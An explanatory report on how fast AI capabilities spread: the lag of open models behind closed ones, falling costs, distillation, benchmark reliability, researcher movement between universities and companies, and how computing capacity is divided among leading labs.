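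Estimates since then have mostly been between two and five months. Epoch AI found an average lag of three months in October 2025 and four months in a later estimate. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out in the summer of 2026. Nathan Lambert argued in his newsletter, Interconnects, that K3 had reduced the lag to three to five months from six to nine, though the earlier figure is debated. The lag is clearly shorter than in 2023, but it hasn't shrunk steadily since 2024.

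People still extend short trends. In June 2026 Dborin, in *Prediction*, extended the trend on one popular index and projected that the lag would reach zero on 3 December 2026. Raschka later found a lag of 93 days for that date. Dborin also averaged 18 benchmarks and found that the lag had stayed at just under five months, which proved a better guide.

According to Mozilla's figures, the length of tasks that open models can do has been doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models, but closed models can do tasks 1.74 times as long. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. However, Mozilla notes that the gap resets with every cycle of releases, so this estimate depends heavily on where in the cycle the data end.

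### How abilities spread while leaders stay ahead

More labs can gain an ability without any of them catching up with the leaders. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain this with a simple model, based on one that Tucker and colleagues had developed for training data in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020). The performance p of a trained model depends on the money i that its developer spends on computing:

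p = fₐ(fₕ(i))

The function fₕ gives how many operations the money buys, and fₐ gives the performance those operations produce. fₕ improves as chips get cheaper, and fₐ improves as researchers find better algorithms.

These improvements have two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more actors can afford it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance. This also benefits the labs with the largest budgets, so by the time a small lab can train the equivalent of last year's best model, they can train a better one.

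The cost of training an image recognition program to 93% accuracy on ImageNet fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power available per dollar doubled about every two years, and that better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given accuracy in image recognition every nine months. Together, these would reduce the cost by a factor of 2^(1/2) × 2^(12/9), or about 3.6, each year. Over four years that is about 160-fold, slightly less than the actual fall.

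The same reasoning gives a rough prediction of the lag. If a leader spends k times as much as a follower, and the cost of a given performance falls by a factor of g each year, the follower will reach the leader's present level after:

lag = log k / log g years

With a budget ten times as large and costs falling 3.6-fold a year, the leader would be 1.8 years ahead. If both also tripled their spending every year, both would progress faster, and the lag would shrink to just under a year. It would then stay there indefinitely, even as the follower kept gaining abilities the leader already had. If the leader's spending grew faster than the follower's, the lag would get longer.

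Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that spending by the leaders is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

Followers can catch up where better performance stops being useful. Pilz and colleagues give the example of programs that read handwritten digits. These passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, leaving the leaders almost nothing to gain while others could still improve. Language models overall seem far from that point, though they may have reached it for simple tasks. Interconnects argues that closed models keep making new, more valuable tasks possible, which leaves open models in "perpetual catch-up".

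A small lead can also be very valuable when people use models to compete against one another. Pilz and colleagues mention automated trading, where a firm can profit from being only slightly faster than its rivals. In such markets, the leader may keep most of the profit even as its lead shrinks.

### The falling price of a given score

The cost of running models has fallen even faster than these training costs. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. For some scores it has fallen faster. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months, a 750-fold drop.

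AISI found a similar contrast between open and closed models. On cybersecurity tasks that both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, released about five months later, cost 28 cents. Part of this 45-fold difference may reflect profit margins, since the comparison uses advertised prices.

According to Epoch AI, models that fit on a consumer graphics card match the performance of leading models within a year or less. Low running costs make it much easier to use an ability but do far less to help developers create it, though lower prices help explain why more developers now appear on the OECD's frontier of price and quality.

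An ability can also have serious consequences after leading models have surpassed it. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, the model six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It did this for six versions of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. Access matters more than the lag here, because an attacker needs only a good enough model, which may be well short of the best.

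### Copying, staff moves and distillation

Followers are closer to the leaders than spending alone would predict. If costs fell 3.6-fold a year and everyone tripled their spending, a three-month lag would mean the leader spent only 1.8 times as much as the follower. The real spending gap is probably much bigger, at least for Chinese labs. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

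Estimates of training compute also suggest that followers have help. In Epoch AI's data, xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, scored 147.4 after training on about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 half a year later with 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than an eightieth as much. Algorithmic progress at the rate seen in image recognition would reduce the compute needed by less than half in that time. GPT-5 used only about 11 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5 and scored slightly higher. Epoch AI calls its compute estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, and xAI may have used compute inefficiently to train Grok 4, but the errors would have to be very large to remove the difference entirely.

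One advantage of following is knowing what works. A leader may run ten experiments to find one successful method, and a follower that reads about the method can skip the nine that failed. Even without a paper, competitors can learn from a successful product which direction is worth trying. Interconnects describes DeepSeek-R1 as the result of a Chinese lab moving very quickly into reasoning models, and Kimi K3 as the result of applying known methods well.

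Leading developers are publishing less, and Pilz and colleagues argue that algorithmic improvements now spread mainly when employees change companies, as well as through leaks and independent rediscovery. An engineer who moves to a rival brings practical knowledge that the first company never published, such as which data to leave out. Competitors or governments might also steal a model's weights, and they could then run the model without any of this knowledge.

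Distillation is a more direct way to copy an ability. A developer sends questions to a strong model, the teacher, collects its answers, and trains another model, the student, to produce similar ones. If the teacher's developer reveals the probability that the teacher gives to each possible next token, the student can learn to match them all by minimising:

loss = −Σ q(v) log p(v)

Here q(v) is the teacher's probability for token v, p(v) is the student's, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. The teacher's probabilities carry more information than its answer alone because they also show which other tokens it could plausibly have produced. A developer that sees only the teacher's text can instead use ordinary training to make the student more likely to produce that text.

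Training text generated by a teacher model can be cheap. A million answers of 2,000 tokens each come to 2 billion tokens, a thousandth of the data used to train Llama 2-70B, and would cost $20,000 at an assumed price of $10 per million tokens. If the answers show their working, the student model can imitate good solutions instead of finding them by trial and error. But the student needs to be fairly capable already, and it may also learn the teacher's mistakes.

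A follower that relies on distillation can't start until it has access to the teacher model, so it will always be somewhat behind. If the leading companies kept their best models internal, or detected and blocked bulk querying, the follower would have no new teachers. Followers could therefore lag only slightly and still depend heavily on a few companies, just as thousands of derivative models on Hugging Face depend on a few base models.

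Nobody outside the labs knows how much of the short lag is due to distillation, because a teacher model's answers would be part of the training data, which developers rarely describe in full. Mozilla examined 16 notable open-weight releases and found that none came with the information about data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Good engineering could also produce a short lag, and benchmark scores alone aren't enough to separate the two explanations.

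Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed labs could pull ahead by training their models directly on feedback from users. This advantage is harder to copy because a company that releases weights sees little of what people do with them, while one that serves millions of people through its own app collects feedback continuously.

### Equal scores and equal ability

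All these estimates of lag assume that two models with the same score are equally capable. Developers can make that assumption wrong by training on questions that resemble the tests. *How far behind are open models?* checks for this by comparing lags on nine public benchmarks with lags on eight private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Open models were four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. Training for public tests would produce this pattern, but the private benchmarks may also test different abilities.

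Developers also choose which results to publish. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, it reported scores on 35 benchmarks. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) notes that K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Artificial Analysis, which runs its own tests, ranked K3 third, behind both models. This ranking broadly supports Moonshot's results in placing K3 near the frontier, but those results had K3 ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol on just over half the benchmarks.

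Tests of real work are more demanding than standard benchmarks, which favour tasks that are easy to grade. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools, and staff judged the results by the standards they apply to one another. In October 2026 the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%.

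In November the newest models from the same two companies nearly tied on Epoch AI's index but not on its work tasks. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on the tasks, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. None of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra did better on the index than GPT-6 Astra had, but its average on the work tasks was the same. If the two rounds were comparable, OpenAI's newer model improved on benchmarks without improving overall at this kind of work.

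The evidence is narrow, however. The October round had only 11 tasks, so a 17-point difference could come from just two tasks that one model did perfectly and the other failed completely. All the tasks came from one research organisation, whose staff graded them by hand.

*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test with a different winner. The team built its 206 tasks with 14 specialist data companies, covering 11 fields including chip design, law, biology and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, although it was weak at software engineering. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had a similar profile on Epoch AI's benchmarks, scoring 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, below Claude Fable 5.1's 167 in software engineering.

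Two models with quite different strengths can therefore nearly tie on a general index, even when the index averages their results fairly. Similarly, a lab three months behind on the index might be level with the leaders in one field and most of a year behind in another, as the separate results for cybersecurity and furniture assembly suggest.

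## Where the researchers and the chips are

Papers, downloads and benchmark scores cover only work that a lab has finished and made public. Counting researchers and chips, which are inputs to research, helps to show which organisations could do research next, and it includes people and machines whose results never become public. But the same inputs can produce very different amounts of research. A company's machine learning staff may work on its advertising system, and half its chips may be used to answer customers' questions.

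### Leading researchers by country and institution

The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026) treats researchers with papers accepted at NeurIPS as the field's top talent. The study used AI tools to process a sample of more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors at the 2025 conference. It follows the method of MacroPolo, a think tank that ran the earlier editions of the study with a much smaller sample. It defines a researcher's origin as the country where they earned their first degree, whatever their nationality.

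| NeurIPS authors | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Working in the United States | 46% | 34% |
| Working in China | 27% | 41% |
| First degree from China | 46% | 57% |
| Chinese graduates who work in China | 57% | 69% |

China overtook the United States in share of authors, but the concentration of authors across countries hardly changed. The two countries together had 73% of the authors in 2022 and 75% in 2025, and their shares contributed 0.28 to the HHI in both years.

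The United States still gains far more researchers than it loses. For every author with an American first degree who works in China, 30 authors with Chinese first degrees work in the United States, down from 46 in 2022. The Carnegie Endowment puts the American net gain at 2,145 researchers and the Chinese net loss at 1,729. These must be counts of people in the sample, since the American share of jobs (34%) is 21 points higher than the American share of first degrees (13%), or about 2,100 people in 10,000.

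Among institutions, Peking University replaced Google at the top of the list. The National University of Singapore rose from 25th to 13th, while ETH Zurich and Oxford dropped out of the ranking. Paper Copilot ranked Tsinghua first for the same conference, perhaps because it counts authorships instead of people.

The study omits researchers who have stopped publishing, so companies' publication policies may partly explain why the American share fell and Google lost its lead.

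### Moves from universities to companies

Employment records can show where people work after they stop publishing. In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) linked people who had published papers to US Census Bureau records that cover over 95% of private-sector jobs. They counted anyone who had published more in AI than in any other field as an AI researcher, and tracked 42,000 of them between 2001 and 2021.

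Industry employed 48% of these researchers in 2001 and 68% in 2019, but its share of AI papers rose only from 27% to 32%. In 2019, universities therefore had about a third of the researchers and two thirds of the papers, or 4.5 times as many papers per person as industry. Paper counts alone would understate industry's share of researchers.

The 68% figure probably overstates industry's share of active research. People enter the data when they publish their first paper, so a former student who now writes ordinary software can still count as an AI researcher. "Industry" also covers every employer outside higher education, including hospitals and nonprofit labs.

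Pay is one likely reason for the shift. Between 2001 and 2021, annual earnings at the top 1% level, in 2015 dollars, rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million in industry and from $301,000 to $392,000 in universities. The share of academic AI researchers who left for industry each year rose from 2.2% to 3.4% over roughly the last decade of the data.

After 2017, more of the researchers under 40 who left went to incumbents, which Akcigit and colleagues define as firms at least 20 years old with at least 1,000 employees. The yearly rate of these moves rose from 2.6% to 3.8%, while the rate of moves to younger or smaller firms stayed at 2.6%.

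Three years after moving to industry, researchers published 65% fewer papers a year and obtained 530% more patents. To estimate this, Akcigit and colleagues compared people who left universities between 2004 and 2018 with people who moved from one university to another. Each comparison matched researchers by field, age and year, and measured how the gap between the two groups had changed since the year before the move. Using only people who changed jobs removes some of the difference between those who are willing to move and those who aren't. For counts of papers and patents, the model gives a coefficient β, which converts to a percentage change like this:

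Change = e^β − 1

The coefficient for papers was −1.04, which means 65% fewer papers (e^−1.04 − 1 = −0.65) relative to researchers who stayed in universities. The coefficient for patents was 1.84, which means 530% more. If both groups wrote three papers a year before the move, and those who stayed in universities still wrote three a year three years later, those in industry would then write about one.

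The rise in patents is small in absolute terms because few academics patent anything. The probability of obtaining a patent in a given year rose by six percentage points, while the probability of publishing a paper fell by 30.

These estimates cover moves to any employer outside higher education, so they don't show that large incumbents reduce publishing more than startups do. People who chose industry may have wanted to publish less anyway, so the effect of the move is less certain than the drop itself. The data cover only the United States and end before ChatGPT's release, so they miss the period in which the leading labs grew fastest.

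Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, matched about 150,000 authors from 89 computer science conferences to profiles on a professional networking site and tracked moves to Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and IBM. Five years after such a move, researchers' output had fallen by 57% relative to that of people who took tenure-track university posts. The fall was smaller for AI papers (46%) than for other computer science papers (65%).

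Part of that gap arises because new professors have to publish to win tenure. Researchers may also publish more than usual just before a move to get hired, which would exaggerate the later fall. Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that the public loses about 1,050 AI papers a year because of moves to the six firms. That number is small, since ICLR alone accepted about five times as many papers in 2026. The researchers who moved also produced a larger number of highly cited AI papers than before, though fewer highly cited papers in other areas.

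Publishing helps researchers move from universities to large firms. Miserocchi and colleagues compared researchers whose first ICLR submission was accepted with similar researchers whose papers were rejected despite similar ratings. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of the six firms by about three percentage points after a year, and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the next two years. The effect was largest for students and postdoctoral researchers. Large firms therefore use papers to pick out people whom universities have trained and tested.

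### Where new PhDs go

Miserocchi and colleagues found that 61% of people who finished a PhD in 2005 worked in academia three years later, compared with 47% of those who finished in 2020. The share in tenure-track posts fell from 26% to 15%, while the share at the six firms rose from 5% to 11%.

More recent data on AI specialists suggest a partial return to universities. Stanford HAI reports the first jobs of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada:

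| First job | 2010 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 76 | 280 | 288 |
| Academia | 72 | 79 | 145 |
| Industry's share, including government jobs in the total | 49% | 77% | 65% |

Stanford HAI argues that these figures challenge the idea of a brain drain. But industry hired slightly more new PhDs in 2024 than in 2022, and its share fell only because academic hiring nearly doubled. Some academic jobs are temporary research posts, and the people in them may later move to companies.

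The rise in academic hiring may already have reversed. The Computing Research Association (CRA), which runs the survey behind these figures, has published 2025 results for all computing PhDs. Among departments that reported every year, industry's share of first jobs fell from 63.1% in 2022 to 54.8% in 2024, then rose to 61.4% in 2025. Departments didn't know what kind of job more than a quarter of their 2025 graduates had taken, so changes of a few points are uncertain.

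### Startups from the leading labs

Researchers have also been leaving the largest labs to start their own. In March 2026 Yann LeCun, a co-founder of Meta's FAIR lab, raised $1.03 billion for AMI, a Paris company less than three months old, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). A month later Ineffable Intelligence, led by the former DeepMind researcher David Silver, raised $1.1 billion, which Fortune (2026) describes as Europe's largest-ever seed investment (a company's first substantial funding). Former Anthropic researchers started Mirendil, which The Information reported was in talks to raise $175 million.

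The only overall count comes from Radical Ventures, a venture capital firm with an interest in making this kind of company look important. *The Rise of the NeoLab* reports that more than 40 "neolabs" raised $40 billion in three years. It uses the term for startups that pursue long-term technical breakthroughs, typically with founders from leading companies or universities. The count therefore isn't limited to startups founded by former staff of the leading labs, or to 2025 and 2026.

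Whether such startups spread research or only relocate it depends partly on the measure. Suppose five labs employ 1,000 researchers each, and a fifth of them leave to form 40 startups of 25 people. The number of actors rises from 5 to 45, but the effective number rises only from 5 to 7.8, because the old labs still employ 80% of the researchers. If the labs then hire replacements from universities, they return to their original size and the universities lose 1,000 people.

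The startups may still broaden the range of ideas. *The Rise of Neolabs and The Talent Squeeze*, by Radical Ventures' head of talent, Likomanova, argues that they have the freedom and capital to explore what incumbents aren't pursuing. LeCun's company, which aims to build systems that handle the physical world better than ChatGPT and similar products, fits that description. A startup that trained another general chatbot would increase the number of labs but add little variety. Employees who leave incumbents for either kind of startup take unpublished knowledge with them, even if the startup publishes nothing.

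Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff, shows that a spin-off can become a leading lab, but repeating this now costs much more. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). That is more than all the neolabs in Radical Ventures' count combined raised in three years.

Counting researchers may also understate the largest labs' capacity. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, Frazier and Chandar (2026) argue that AI expertise is concentrating in a "Silicon Tower", whose staff use models months ahead of the public's. They cite an OpenAI figure that AI agents do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for each day its median researcher works. A day of agent work may be worth less than a researcher's day, but a lab that can run many agents needs fewer people for the same research, so its capacity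 depends more on chips.

### How much computing the leading labs use

Epoch AI measures computing capacity in H100 equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. It divides a chip's peak speed in 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, therefore count as about 2.3 million H100s. Chips rarely reach their peak speed in practice.

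In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. In September Epoch AI published firmer estimates for the same date. SpaceXAI is the new name for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The last two columns divide the median estimates by two possible world totals:

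| Developer, end of 2025 | H100 equivalents | 90% range | Share of 16 million | Share of 12 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 11% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 10% | 13% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 7% | 10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6% | 8% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 4% | 5% |
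| All five | 6,127,000 | | 38% | 51% |

The world total of running chips is uncertain because installation takes time. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running, and if it takes six months, about 12 million. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, reported that its installation time had fallen from about three months to a few weeks, which supports the higher total and a combined share well under half. But chip makers sometimes record a sale before the data centre receives the hardware, which lengthens the delay between sale and use.

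The September estimates therefore support the May conclusion, though the five labs could have slightly more than half. None of the five dominates. The HHI among them is 0.22, equivalent to 4.5 equal users, and OpenAI's lead over DeepMind is much smaller than the error in either estimate.

### How the estimates work

OpenAI's figure is among the most reliable because the company disclosed the electrical power of the data centres it uses: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts power into computing capacity by assuming a mix of chips for each year. Its results imply that each H100 equivalent needed about 1,900 watts in 2023 and 1,100 in 2025, because newer chips did more computing with the same electricity. Capacity therefore grew about 17-fold in two years, while power grew less than tenfold.

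OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, which gives a rough check. If its fleet grew steadily through the year, it averaged about 1.06 million H100 equivalents, or 9.3 billion hours of use, at about $1.70 per H100-hour. Using plausible rental prices, Epoch AI finds that the two methods broadly agree.

Another comparison gives a lower share. Stanford HAI puts the world's AI data centre capacity in 2025 at 29.6 gigawatts, and OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts would be 6% of that. Newer chips could explain part of the difference, because they do more computing per watt than the average chip. The world figure may also include capacity that wasn't yet in use.

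DeepMind's share is harder to estimate. Google owned about five million H100 equivalents, of which perhaps four million were running. About half of Google's machine learning compute goes to its cloud business, but that half includes some use of DeepMind's Gemini models by business customers. DeepMind shares the other half with systems such as video recommendation. Epoch AI has to estimate how much of each half to count as DeepMind's, so it gives a range of one million to 2.5 million H100 equivalents.

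Epoch AI combines such uncertain quantities by simulation. It draws a plausible value for each, calculates the total, and repeats this many times. The range in the table covers the middle 90% of the results. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) acknowledges that choosing the plausible values involves some guesswork, and if those are wrong, the range will be wrong too.

The totals also depend on what counts as a lab's own use. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on chips that OpenAI doesn't control. Counting those chips might raise OpenAI's total by about 25%, and a similar adjustment would apply to Anthropic.

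All five developers are American. Epoch AI started with the firms it knew best and doesn't yet cover Chinese labs, although more NeurIPS authors now work in China than in the United States. The figures therefore can't show how research computing is divided between the two countries.

Chip totals also include compute that labs use to serve customers. OpenAI used roughly half of its 2025 compute this way and half, perhaps 870,000 H100 equivalents, for research and training. Two labs with the same total compute could have very different research capacity if one had far more customers.

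### Owning, renting and using

Ownership of AI chips looks more concentrated than their use, judging by these five labs. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and Meta owned about a tenth. Those two shares alone bring the HHI for owners to at least 0.07, so the effective number of owners is at most about 14. The five labs' shares of use add only about 0.03 to the HHI for users, although other large users would raise it.

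OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent it from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Renting spreads access to computing, because a young company can reach the frontier without building data centres. But the owners decide who gets scarce chips and at what price, and Google supplies Anthropic while competing with it.

A rental contract can also change which labs use the most chips without changing who owns them. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent its Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic. Colossus 1 has about 300,000 H100 equivalents. Transferring that many would raise Anthropic's end-of-2025 total by a quarter and halve SpaceXAI's.

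OpenAI's computing capacity rose about 4.5-fold in 2025 while the world's tripled, so its share must have grown by about half. Epoch AI gives an example of where this could lead. If OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20% of the world's compute and grew a third faster than the total each year, they would have about 80% within five years. The example is not a forecast, and limits on chip production would eventually constrain such growth. By the same arithmetic, though, a combined share below half in 2025 could soon become a large majority.

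### Public and university computing

Public programmes are tiny by comparison. The Swiss universities' programme has 10,000 H100s. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had 174 times that capacity, or 87 times counting only the half it used for research and training. If Ineffable Intelligence spent its whole first funding round on chips, it could buy about 37,000 H100s at the 2024 price, nearly four times the Swiss total.

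The National Science Foundation's 2026 award could buy fewer than 1,200 H100s, about as much capacity as OpenAI added every eight hours during 2025. Split equally among the roughly 900 research teams and educators in the American pilot, that would be little more than one chip each. A programme of that size can give many more people access to computing, but it barely changes how total computing capacity is distributed.
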